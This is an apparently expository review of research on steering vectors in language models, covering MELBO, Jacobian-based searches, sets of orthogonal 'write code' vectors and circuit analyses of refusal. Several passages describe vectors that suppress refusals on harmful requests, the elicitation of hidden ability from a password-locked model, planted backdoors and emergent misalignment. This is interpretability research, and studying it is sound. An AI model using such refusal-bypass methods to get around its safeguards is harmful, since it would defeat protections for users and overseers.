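*ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), a four-day project from an AI safety training program, repeated the search with 128 vectors on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. It found a vector that reduced refusals, three that made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, and two that made it respond like a crisis hotline, even when asked for the nearest airport. Many of the other vectors were meaningless, and none reproduced the Minecraft effect. The useful range of vector lengths was narrow. Answers had already begun to lose coherence at about 75% of the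 length that produced the most variety, and were mostly nonsense at about 125% of it.

### Hundreds of vectors at once

Mack's next method, in *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), learns many vectors together. It approximates everything the model does between the two layers with a network that has one hidden layer:

h(Rθ) − h(0) ≈ α₁σ(v₁ᵀθ)u₁ + … + α_mσ(v_mᵀθ)u_m

Here θ is the direction added at the early layer, and h is now averaged over tokens and prompts. Each vᵢ is a direction the model responds to and serves as a steering vector, uᵢ is the direction in which the later activations then change, αᵢ sets the strength of the response, and σ is a fixed function. When σ is an exponential function, the training objective closely resembles MELBO's, with an added penalty for redundant vectors. The final vectors don't have to be orthogonal. Learning 512 vectors from one prompt takes about 30 seconds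 on a single high-end chip for a model with 7 billion parameters.

After others had built on MELBO to find hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code, Mack looked for a similar abundance in how models recognize harmful requests. Mack trained 512 vectors on eight harmful instructions in Qwen 1.5 7B Chat, then scored each vector by how strongly the steered model preferred "Sure" to "Sorry" as the first word of its answer. This preference was measured as a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A threshold of 5, which Mack calls arbitrary, left 240 vectors. They seemed to make the model comply in only slightly different ways.

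These vectors overlap heavily along a few directions, although Mack argues that they aren't concentrated in a smaller subspace because they are linearly independent by a comfortable margin. The absolute cosine between two of them averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the average squared cosine was 0.36² + 0.19² ≈ 0.17. The inverse of the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector with itself, estimates how many dimensions the set effectively fills. It would be 1 if all 240 vectors lay along one line and 240 if they were all orthogonal. Here it is about 6, compared with about 227 for random vectors in a model of this width. Each vector has a component outside the span of the others, but "more than 200 directions" overstates how different they are.

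Mack then tested whether the 240 vectors are noisy copies of one true direction. If they are, averaging them should cancel the noise, and the average should work better than any single vector.

| Intervention | Typical single vector | Best single vector | Average of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 |
| Ablated | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 |

The average did best under ablation but not under addition. To explain this, Mack proposes that the model has one primary direction, which it normally uses to process harmful requests, and many secondary directions that have an effect only when someone adds them. The ablation results are decent evidence for the secondary directions, since the model still preferred "Sorry" after a typical vector was ablated. The addition results are less clear, because picking the best of 240 vectors gives it an advantage, and that vector may also make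 "Sure" more likely for reasons unrelated to harm.

The method also recovered part of a hidden ability. Other researchers had trained a version of DeepSeek-Math 7B to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the model scored 65% with the password and 3% without it. Mack used 32 questions to choose the best vector. On 100 other questions, that vector raised the score without the password to 23%.

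These searches still have a target of a sort, because someone chooses the prompts. Mack finds that when a search uses ten or more prompts, many of the vectors correspond to the most salient concept in those prompts. So a search on harmful instructions finds many refusal vectors partly because refusal is what those prompts have in common.

### Steering without a search

For a short vector, the change at the later layer is nearly linear:

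h(Rv) − h(0) ≈ R J v

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the later activations with respect to the earlier ones. Its right singular vectors are orthogonal directions at the early layer, ranked by how much J amplifies them. In this approximation, the first one maximizes the MELBO objective, and repeating the search with the orthogonality rule gives the second, then the third. Directions that J sends to zero make up its null space.

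The approximation also explains why random vectors have so little effect. On average, J multiplies the squared length of a random vector by the mean of J's squared singular values. If a model with 5,120 dimensions amplified 100 directions twentyfold and left the rest at their original length, a random vector would grow only about threefold. Their weak effect therefore shows that sensitive directions are a small share of the space, but there could still be hundreds of them.

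In 2024, a reader suggested using the Jacobian, but Mack was doubtful because a nearly equivalent calculation had found nothing interesting in Qwen 1.8B. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) showed that it works in newer models. They start with random vectors and repeatedly multiply them by JᵀJ, which makes the most amplified directions dominate. This takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. They compared their vectors with MELBO's in Qwen3 14B on seven evaluations of risky traits. The two methods were about equally effective when judged by answer probabilities, and MELBO was modestly better when a language model judged generated text. Both steered more strongly than difference-in-means vectors.

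*Power Steering* (2026), a longer account of the method, computes the top 12 vectors for every pair of layers in a model. A filter kept the vectors that changed the model's predictions most, though some of these affected only formatting. The method worked best on prompts where the model had to choose between competing behaviors. In Qwen3 8B, many vectors reversed a refusal, including several from the same pair of layers. The method guarantees that vectors from the same pair are orthogonal, but not that more than one will reverse a refusal. On open-ended prompts, most vectors changed only the style, but one vector made the model refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper.

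The method also reproduced MELBO's arithmetic result. The best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B Base from 6% to 90%. It also raised accuracy on similar problems, such as those with three variables (from 6% to 85%), but lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%. The unsteered model already got 97.5% of the multiplications right when asked directly, so the vector probably helps it handle the format of the problems.

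### Searching with adapters

Another approach is to first train adapters that make a model's output differ from the original, then derive a steering vector from them. A researcher trained 20 sets of small adapters on Qwen 1.5 14B, each with one adapter for every one of the model's 48 layers. The loss rewarded predictions for differing from the original model's and, to prevent gibberish, for being confident. The researcher then used the average change each set caused in the activations as a steering vector.

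To judge the vectors, a language model summarized how each set of adapters changed the model's answers, and separately summarized the changes from the matching vector. The similarity between the two groups of summaries ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86. The top five vectors counted as successes. Three of them cleanly controlled a recognizable trait: asking follow-up questions, preachiness or empathy. The cutoff is hard to interpret because summaries of two unrelated changes in tone might also be fairly similar.

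One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector didn't reproduce the rudeness. Some behaviors may need different changes on different tokens, which a single fixed vector can't provide. The other methods, which search for vectors, would miss such behaviors.

### Would it have found emergent misalignment?

An unsupervised search is most useful if it reveals behavior that nobody expected. One online post examined whether unsupervised methods could have predicted emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it. The post found no claim that a method based only on a model's outputs could have done so. Several explanations drew on model internals, including Dunefsky's one-example vectors and the shared direction that Soligo and colleagues found, but all came after the discovery. A fairer test would use training data that causes some broad change not yet made public.

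Dunefsky's vectors also needed harmful code as a target. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025), he calls MELBO's lack of supervision "a double-edged sword", because the method can find behaviors nobody thought to look for but isn't guaranteed to find any particular one. Someone who ran MELBO on a coding prompt could have found a vector that causes broad misalignment without noticing, because they would have had to ask the steered model about something other than code to see it.

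### Does the model use these directions itself?

A search that rewards large downstream effects, like a search by addition alone, can select directions that the model doesn't use in normal operation. Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, later layers multiply the first by 3 and the second by 10, and the second is zero on every ordinary prompt. The search would choose the second axis first because changes along it have the larger downstream effect, but ablating that axis would change nothing on those prompts.

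Sensitivity may also have little to do with the behavior. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the curvature of a steering loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the vector changes, depends mainly on the Jacobian of the later layers and not on the behavior the loss measures.

Mack accepts that the directions may not explain a model's ordinary behavior. The search is meant to find out what a model could do, perhaps in response to a trigger nobody has tried, so restricting it to directions that ordinary prompts activate would defeat its purpose.

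Defenders of MELBO still have good reasons to think it finds something natural. The search doesn't target any behavior, so coherent behaviors would be surprising unless the model already had them. Vectors found on one prompt work on others, and random vectors of the same length mostly do nothing. The backdoors are the best evidence, because the researchers had put those behaviors into the model.

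These arguments support the claim that the behaviors belong to the model, but they provide less evidence about the directions. A vector might produce the cheese response through a different mechanism than the trigger numbers do. A researcher could check this by giving the model the trigger, measuring whether the activations move along the vector, and then ablating the vector to see whether the response stops.

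*Power Steering* tests whether steering directions occur naturally by comparing the component of unsteered MLP outputs along each steering vector with the component along random directions. For the vector that raised arithmetic accuracy to 90%, the ratio of the two was 3.68 on arithmetic problems and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics. A second vector that improved accuracy about as much had the reverse pattern, with ratios of 2.18 and 5.37, so these directions don't seem to be consistently specific to arithmetic.

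Even at a ratio of 3.68, the direction accounts for only about 0.4% of the output's squared length in a model of this width. The unsteered model was mostly guessing on these arithmetic problems, so the direction was present even when the model wasn't reasoning step by step. It may represent something about arithmetic problems in general, and lead to step-by-step reasoning only when someone adds much more of it than the model normally produces.

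## How can hundreds of orthogonal vectors all make a model write code?

Mack's 240 compliance vectors overlap so heavily that they fill only about six dimensions. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) reports a much larger set of vectors that are all orthogonal to each other.

The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The first vector, θ₀, came from MELBO. Added at layer 8, it made the model answer in Python, even when the prompt was a dangerous request that the model normally refuses. Jacob G-W then searched for other vectors with the same effect. Write z(θ) for the activation at layer 16, averaged over tokens, when θ is added at layer 8. The search uses gradient descent to minimize

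‖z(θ) − z(θ₀)‖

and after each step removes any component of θ along θ₀ or along the vectors it has already found, so each new vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank toward zero, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. Most of the code was Python, though vector 893 made the model write JavaScript. The effect began to fail soon afterwards, and vector 894 made it mix refusal with code. From about vector 1,032, most vectors made the model either refuse or comply in ordinary prose, and from about 1,300 it mostly refused.

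Jacob G-W also compared the model's next-token predictions under each vector with those under θ₀. The KL divergence stayed near zero until about vector 700, then swung between low and high values, and finally stayed high. This measurement covers only the last token of the training prompt, but Jacob G-W reports that the vectors also work on other kinds of prompts.

MELBO fixed the length of θ₀ at 7, while the later code vectors have lengths of about 20. When Jacob G-W scaled some of these down to 7, the model refused as usual. The search did not penalize length, so shorter vectors with the same effect may exist.

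### What happens when the vectors are averaged?

When steered with the average of the first 20 generated vectors, the model gave an ordinary refusal. With the average of the first three, it complied in prose, and with the average of the first two, it sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused.

One commenter pointed out that the average of orthogonal vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. If n orthogonal vectors each have length a, their sum has squared length na², so their average has length a/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20, the average has length 4.5. Even an average of eight has length 7.1, about the length at which the single vectors failed. Multiplying the average by √n restores the original length. Jacob G-W tried this, and the rescaled averages did produce code.

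Together, the two results help to show what the model responds to. Consider three simple rules for when it writes code:

| What must be large enough | Plain average of 20 vectors | Average of 20, rescaled to length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The component along one direction that all the vectors share | Code | Code |
| The total length of any mixture of code vectors | No code | Code |
| The component along at least one of the code vectors | No code | No code |

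The first rule predicts that plain averages will work, because averaging keeps a shared component at full length, as it would for Dunefsky's vectors. The third rule predicts that rescaling won't help, since each of the 20 vectors contributes a component of only 20/√20 ≈ 4.5. Only the second rule matches both results.

The second rule can't be the whole explanation. The 800 vectors span 39% of the model's dimensions, so a random vector of length 32 typically has a component of length 20 within their span. If only the length of that component mattered, nearly any random vector of length 32 would make the model write code. The sign of each component probably matters too, as it does in a concept cone. Jacob G-W averaged the vectors with equal positive weights, so he tested only the middle of such a cone. A mixture such as v₁ − v₂ would test whether the signs matter.

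Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how other models respond to mixtures. They rotated an early activation toward one direction, toward another, or toward a mixture of the two, and recorded how far it had to turn before a late layer changed substantially. Small rotations had almost no effect, which may be why short code vectors fail. To describe the mixtures, they fitted an exponent p in

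xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

where x and y are the components along the two directions at the point of change, each divided by the amount needed when that direction acts alone. If only total length matters in these units, p is 2. If each direction has its own threshold, p is much larger. A single shared direction whose contributions add up would give 1.

The average was 2.21 for pairs of MELBO vectors, 2.42 for pairs of difference-in-means directions and 2.03 for random pairs. These values are close to the total-length rule but slightly favor the original directions over their mixtures. However, the experiment measured how far activations moved, not what the model wrote. Running it on pairs of Jacob G-W's vectors and measuring the probability of code would distinguish the three rules much better than a few averages can.

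### One shared code direction

Several commenters suggested that there is one true code direction d, that each vector contains a little of it, and that the rest of each vector has hardly any effect. A high-dimensional space has room for many vectors with a small component along d, but if the vectors are orthogonal, there is a strict limit on how large those components can all be.

Let v₁, …, v_n be orthogonal vectors of length 1. If we subtract from d its component along each of them, the squared length of what remains can't be negative:

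0 ≤ ‖d − (v₁ᵀd)v₁ − … − (v_nᵀd)v_n‖² = 1 − (v₁ᵀd)² − … − (v_nᵀd)²

The squared cosines therefore sum to at most 1, a result known as Bessel's inequality. If every vector has a cosine of at least α with d, then

nα² ≤ 1

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves that this limit can be reached. The largest possible number of vectors is 1/α² rounded down, or the number of dimensions if that is smaller. At a cosine (α) of 0.3, the maximum is 11 vectors, though one commenter initially thought there would be room for a huge number. For 800 vectors, α can be at most 0.035.

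Computed vectors are never perfectly orthogonal, so it is worth checking how much a small overlap changes the limit. Suppose the cosine between any two vectors is at most δ, and let s be their sum. Then sᵀd is at least nα, and the squared length of s is at most n + n(n − 1)δ. Since sᵀd can't exceed the length of s,

n²α² ≤ n + n(n − 1)δ

which, when δ is less than α², gives

n ≤ (1 − δ)/(α² − δ)

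For α = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the maximum number of vectors rises only from 11 to 12. A similar argument in the comments gave a looser limit of 23. Small overlaps matter more when there are many vectors. With pairwise cosines of 0.001, the largest α for 800 vectors rises from 0.035 to 0.047. Once δ exceeds α², the number of possible vectors can grow exponentially with the dimension. Overlaps probably don't explain Jacob G-W's result, because the search removed them after every step and left only rounding error.

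In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2048 = 0.022, so a cosine of 0.035 is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. About 5% of random directions have a larger cosine with d. At least one of the 800 code vectors has a cosine of 0.035 or less, so at length 20 its component along d is at most 0.7. If a component this small is enough to produce code, about one in twenty random vectors of the same length should produce code too.

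This conflicts with Mack and Turner's impression, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, that random vectors do little more than reword an answer. But someone who tried only a few random vectors could easily miss an effect that appears in one out of twenty. Steering Jacob G-W's model with 200 random vectors of length 20 would be a better test. If the purely linear account is right, about 11 of them should produce code.

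The linear account explains why the later vectors need to be long. To have a component of 0.7 along d, a vector of length 7 needs a cosine of 0.10 with d, but a vector of length 20 needs only 0.035. Shrinking a later vector to length 7 would make its component along d too small. But by the same reasoning, a vector pointing exactly along d would need a length of only 0.7, a tenth of the length of θ₀. MELBO searches for vectors with unusually large effects for their length, so it would be surprising if it had found θ₀ instead of d.

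The failure of plain averages is stronger evidence against the shared-direction account. Jacob G-W ran only a few informal tests, but averaging 20 vectors should have preserved the shared component exactly, and the model still refused. The success of the rescaled averages only weakly supports the account, because the total-length rule also predicts it. A shared direction could still be part of the explanation if the overall change must also be large enough to shift the model from its usual behavior.

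Researchers could look for a shared direction, d, in two ways. The first, suggested by a commenter, is to start the search from a supervised vector, such as the difference in means between code and prose. If that vector were close to d, every later vector would have to be nearly orthogonal to d, and few should work. The second is to compute the gradient of the log-probability of code with respect to the steering vector, which gives the readout direction for code to first order. If the vectors share that direction, nearly all of their cosines with it should be positive, whereas about half should be negative for unrelated vectors.

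### Many inputs with one output

The vectors may instead have little in common at layer 8 but become similar by layer 16. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they can turn very different changes into the same result. A linear map could also do this by ignoring whatever distinguishes the vectors. But it would then give the average of the 20 vectors the same output as each one, which again conflicts with the failure of plain averages.

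One commenter checked for this convergence using a harmless prompt about feeding a cat. The other code vectors produced layer-16 activations nearly parallel to those produced by the first, although the last vectors in the series, which were also the ones that often failed to produce code, matched less well. With random steering vectors, the cosine similarities were much lower.

The search was designed to make layer-16 activations match, so high cosines on the training prompt would be weak evidence. The match on a new prompt is better evidence because it shows that the vectors didn't merely fit the activations of one sentence. The random baseline may not be a fair comparison. Random vectors with little effect would leave the layer-16 activations almost unchanged, and therefore almost parallel to one another, so the low cosines suggest that these random vectors were strong enough to disrupt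 the model.

Mack's two orthogonal vectors for suppressing refusal also caused similar changes at a later layer, even though nobody trained them to match. The layer-16 result is therefore probably not just a product of Jacob G-W's objective.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations along circles in activation space and measured where the following layers squeeze nearby points together and where they spread them apart. Activations from real text lie in regions where the layers squeeze points together, which the researchers call attracting basins. These basins are separated by barriers, where the layers spread points apart. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, later layers gradually processed them more like natural ones.

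Steering seems to move activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fall into three separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text toward Chinese, adjusting the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the next basin. On web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% with the best fixed strength. This modest improvement is evidence that the basins affect what the model writes.

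If code has its own basin, many orthogonal vectors could lead into it. A vector that is too short would leave the activation in its original basin, and later layers would pull it back. This explanation fits the failures at length 7, the failure of plain averages and the similarity at layer 16. It would also explain why rescaling an average helps, as long as the code basin includes the region between the original vectors.

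But nobody has shown that a code basin extends in 800 orthogonal directions. Finlayson and colleagues studied larger models and examined only one or two directions at a time. The general idea that many inputs lead to one output also doesn't predict how many vectors should work, since it is as consistent with 8 as with 800.

### Redundant storage

Jacob G-W first hypothesized that the model stores common features in several places. Because of superposition, features can interfere with one another. A model that often combines "code" with other features might have several orthogonal directions for it and use whichever interferes least with the rest of the text. A commenter suggested instead that early in training, the model may not yet represent what different examples of code have in common, so it could learn a separate representation for each kind.

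The interference version predicts that more common features have more vectors. To test this, Jacob G-W repeated the search with three other MELBO vectors, which made the model write as an alien species, produce science and mathematics problems, or stop refusing. The KL divergence stayed near zero for many of the code and anti-refusal vectors but for fewer of the others, which at first seemed to support the hypothesis. But after reading more of the outputs, Jacob G-W concluded that the alien persona and the science problems also had about 800 working vectors each. Writing as an alien is surely much rarer in training data than writing code, so the similar numbers are evidence against the hypothesis.

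Jacob G-W doubted that a model would need 800 copies of one feature, and reserving 39% of the available dimensions for code would be a wasteful way to avoid interference. If the copies were equally natural, we might also expect them to work at similar lengths, but the later vectors needed to be nearly three times as long as θ₀. There could still be some redundancy, with a few natural directions among the hundreds that work.

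### Unnatural inputs

The extra length suggests that the later vectors may push the model outside its normal range of activations. They would then resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. The model would be writing code in response to a strange input, and the vectors would reveal little about how it represents code.

Being outside the normal set doesn't distinguish these vectors from other steering vectors. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, a steered activation almost never exactly equals one that a prompt could produce. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so they can produce only isolated points in a continuous space, and a shift from one of these points will almost certainly miss all the others. The result holds for random vectors and difference-in-means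 vectors alike, so it applies to θ₀ as much as to the vectors of length 20. Any difference between them must be in how far they move the activation from natural ones, which the proof doesn't address.

One of Jacob G-W's two reasons for doubting that the vectors are adversarial was that different concepts seemed to have different numbers of working vectors. The later count of about 800 for several concepts weakens this argument, and ordinary adversarial examples also vary in number. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 orthogonal changes per image that made a classifier misread handwritten digits, but more than 200 for the most vulnerable images.

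Their method also shows that the adversarial explanation and the shared-direction explanation can both be true. They built each set of orthogonal changes so that every member had the same small component along the gradient of the classifier's loss. When they tested random mixtures of a set's members, with the same maximum length, 99% fooled the classifier. A large orthogonal set whose mixtures also work can therefore come from one sensitive direction, without the classifier storing anything redundantly.

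The other reason is that the code vectors work on many prompts, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had to find a new set of changes for each image. This is better evidence that the vectors affect something general in the model, but it doesn't show that they are natural. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt's activations, and a large enough push could move all of them into the same unusual region.

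If a search with a length penalty still found hundreds of vectors of about length 7, the extra length would be an artifact of the method. A researcher could also measure how natural the steered activations are. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations typically grow in length as they pass through a block of layers, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. At the best layer in each model, a threshold on this growth separated the two kinds well. The same measurement could show whether the vectors of length 20 produce less natural activations than θ₀ does.

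### Separate vectors for code tokens

A commenter suggested that each vector represents one token that usually appears in code. The vector would make later layers produce that token soon and plan a piece of code around it. There could plausibly be about 800 such tokens. The hypothesis also explains why averages of the vectors fail, since a mixture of token vectors needn't represent any token.

The rescaled averages count against this hypothesis, because an average of many token vectors should fail at any length, but these produced code. The published examples don't support it either. Jacob G-W printed pure code samples from θ₀ and from generated vectors 1, 2, 14, 129 and 893, and all six begin with the keyword "class". If each vector represented a different token, we would expect more varied openings. However, the search trained every vector to imitate θ₀, which might favor similar openings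 even if the vectors worked differently. The alien persona results are also hard to explain this way, because the persona would need hundreds of tokens of its own.

One could test this hypothesis directly by measuring which tokens each vector makes more likely, both immediately and a few words later. If it is right, each vector should favor a different set of tokens, even when the resulting programs look alike.

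### Are these directions active when the model writes code normally?

Jacob G-W proposed a simple test that, unlike all of these experiments, doesn't add vectors to the model. A researcher would ask the model for code, record its layer-8 activations, and check whether any of the vectors are strongly present. The same measurement on prose would show which components are specific to code.

| Explanation | What should appear at layer 8 during ordinary coding |
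|---|---|
| One shared direction | A small positive shift along nearly every vector |
| Many inputs with one output | No particular pattern |
| Redundant storage | Strong activity along a few vectors at a time, with different ones for different code |
| Unnatural inputs | No more activity than along comparable random directions |
| Separate code tokens | A rise along one vector shortly before its token appears |

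Any 800 orthogonal directions in this model would capture, on average, 39% of the squared length of a randomly oriented difference between code and prose. A large total across all the vectors would therefore mean little, so the researcher would need to look at the signs and sizes of the individual components.

Jacob G-W published the vectors and the code, and the model is small, so the test would be easy to run, but nobody seems to have reported doing it. Comparing θ₀ with the later vectors would be especially useful. If ordinary coding moved activations along θ₀ but not along the others, θ₀ would be a plausible part of the model's own representation of code, while the others would be artificial ways of producing the same output.

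## Do distinct directions act through the same machinery?

Jacob G-W's code vectors differ at layer 8 but produce similar activations at layer 16. That fits a single mechanism with many inputs, but vectors can also reach similar activations through different components. To distinguish these two possibilities, researchers have to trace which components carry each vector's effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) does this for refusal.

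### Tracing a vector's effect

We can treat a transformer as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output through the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these edges that accounts for some behavior. Here the behavior is the change that a steering vector causes, so the circuit consists of the edges that carry the vector's effect to the output.

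Cheng and colleagues run the model on the same text with and without the steering vector. An edge matters if changing it alone to its steered value moves the output toward the steered answer. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimate these effects from gradients. They then keep the highest-scoring edges that lie on an unbroken path from the steering layer to the output.

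To score a circuit, let m be the logit of the token that the steered model would choose minus the logit of the token that the unsteered model would choose. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) comes from the fully steered model, m(∅) from the unsteered one, and m(C) from a model in which only the edges in C carry the steering effect. Suppose m is −4 without steering and 6 with it. A circuit that brings m to 4.5 has a faithfulness of 8.5/10 = 0.85, which is the threshold Cheng and colleagues use. They average the score over the positions in an answer where the two models would choose different tokens.

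For the difference-in-means vector, about a tenth of the edges were enough:

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer on | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges outside a circuit had near-zero faithfulness, so the model doesn't seem to have a second complete route for the same vector.

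### Three vectors, nearly one circuit

Cheng and colleagues then trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama, at the same layers. One was trained to raise the probability of example answers, and the other to favor the desired answer over its opposite in pairs of answers. The cosines between vectors from the three methods were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Their circuits were much more alike. About 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector were also in a larger circuit for another. Two random circuits, each with a tenth of all edges, would share only about 10% of their edges.

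Two circuits can overlap without doing the same thing, so Cheng and colleagues also steered with one vector while letting only the edges from another vector's circuit carry the effect. Every such swap preserved most of the faithfulness, while random circuits twice the size had faithfulness below 10%.

This is good evidence that the three vectors work through the same components, but two details make it less surprising. A cosine of 0.10 is about five standard deviations above zero in models of this width, so the vectors could share a small component that accounts for much of their effect. The two trained vectors were also partly trained to imitate the difference-in-means vector, because the researchers used it to steer the model when generating example answers to harmful requests.

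The random circuits are a weak baseline too, since a random set of edges would transmit almost any vector's effect poorly. A circuit for steering another behavior would be a better comparison. In Gemma, 34 of the 100 most important edges for the difference-in-means vector lead directly to the output layer, and vectors for unrelated behaviors might need some of the same edges to change the next word. Haseeb and Tahir cite earlier work by Li and Subramani that found substantial overlap between circuits for different tasks. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer per model, so their results don't show how much of the shared circuit is specific to refusal.

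### Which components carry the effect

An attention head uses queries and keys to select which earlier tokens to attend to, and copies information from those tokens as values. Cheng and colleagues blocked the difference-in-means vector's influence on different parts of the model and measured how much of its effect on refusal disappeared. They averaged the results over three models and over both inducing and suppressing refusal.

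| What the researchers blocked | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All influence on where heads attend | 8.83% |
| All influence on the values heads copy | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to those values | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17% |

Freezing attention patterns caused a loss of at most 15% in any model and task. The vector therefore mostly changes what attention heads pass on and has little effect on which tokens they attend to.

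The steering vector's direct contribution to a head's values is easy to interpret because, apart from a scaling factor, it produces the same output vector for every prompt. Cheng and colleagues compared these outputs with the model's vocabulary. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, all three steering vectors produced words close to "forbidden". A head in layer 25 produced words about harm for two of the vectors but not for the one trained on example answers, so the vectors don't use every component in the same way.

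Vectors with low cosine similarity can share a circuit, perhaps because much of the difference between them lies in entries that have little influence on refusal. Setting about 85% of a vector's entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama preserved most of its effect. The entries that mattered overlapped across methods more than chance would predict.

### A route the model doesn't normally use

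Two vectors can have the same effect even if one of them works through a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behavior during an intervention.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden numbers. Given an input x, the network computes

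h = (x, 0, x), then output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so its axis lies in the null space. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Their intervention is patching, which copies the component along a unit vector v from one run into another:

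h_patched = h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v

Patching values from a run with x′ = 5 into a run with x = 1 succeeds if the output changes from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First axis | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second axis | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third axis | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither of the first two axes works alone, but their diagonal works perfectly. The two inputs differ along the first axis, and because the diagonal combines both axes, that difference changes the second number, which then changes the output. The third number, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1.

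The diagonal also passes the usual steering tests. Adding it raises the output through the second number. Ablating it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is −x + x = 0, the same as when the third axis is ablated. The diagonal and the third axis are orthogonal, so ablating either leaves the component along the other unchanged. A search could therefore find two orthogonal directions that both pass the addition and ablation tests in a network that normally uses only one of them.

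Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, so the other name is the right continuation. A gradient search inside one MLP found a direction that, when patched, reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction in the null space of the MLP's output weights, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, so the MLP as a whole wasn't carrying the signal.

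A direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect without the part that the relevant later heads ignore. The full direction closed 140.7% of the gap, meaning that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name, and the remaining part closed 127.5%. The full direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction those heads were most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues expect fewer artificial routes in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers compute for a token must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass any single MLP.

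That is reassuring about most steering vectors, since researchers usually add them to the residual stream. But adding a vector, unlike patching, can change behavior through a dormant direction alone.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the null-space check to the third axis of the toy network, which is supposed to be the genuine direction. The part of this axis outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the check.

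This calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is only 0.45. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, it keeps the whole effect, but so does the remainder of the artificial diagonal, because it points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of the effect, more than the genuine axis does. The check can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

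They argue more generally that real inputs move activations within only part of the space, and that this part need not avoid the null space of later layers. A direction that accurately describes how activations vary will therefore often include a component with no effect. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden coordinates can make the diagonal the genuine direction.

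Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Closing 46.7% of the logit gap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues object that the directions in a separate experiment on factual recall probably wouldn't generalize, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each one to a single pair of facts.

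Makelov and colleagues' strongest evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A random MLP can't have learned to represent the order of names, so a successful intervention there doesn't reveal anything learned in training. Both groups accept the residual-stream direction and disagree mainly about directions inside MLPs.

### How often do interventions take the wrong route?

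In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, and switching them off shows which interventions depend on them. The tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she".

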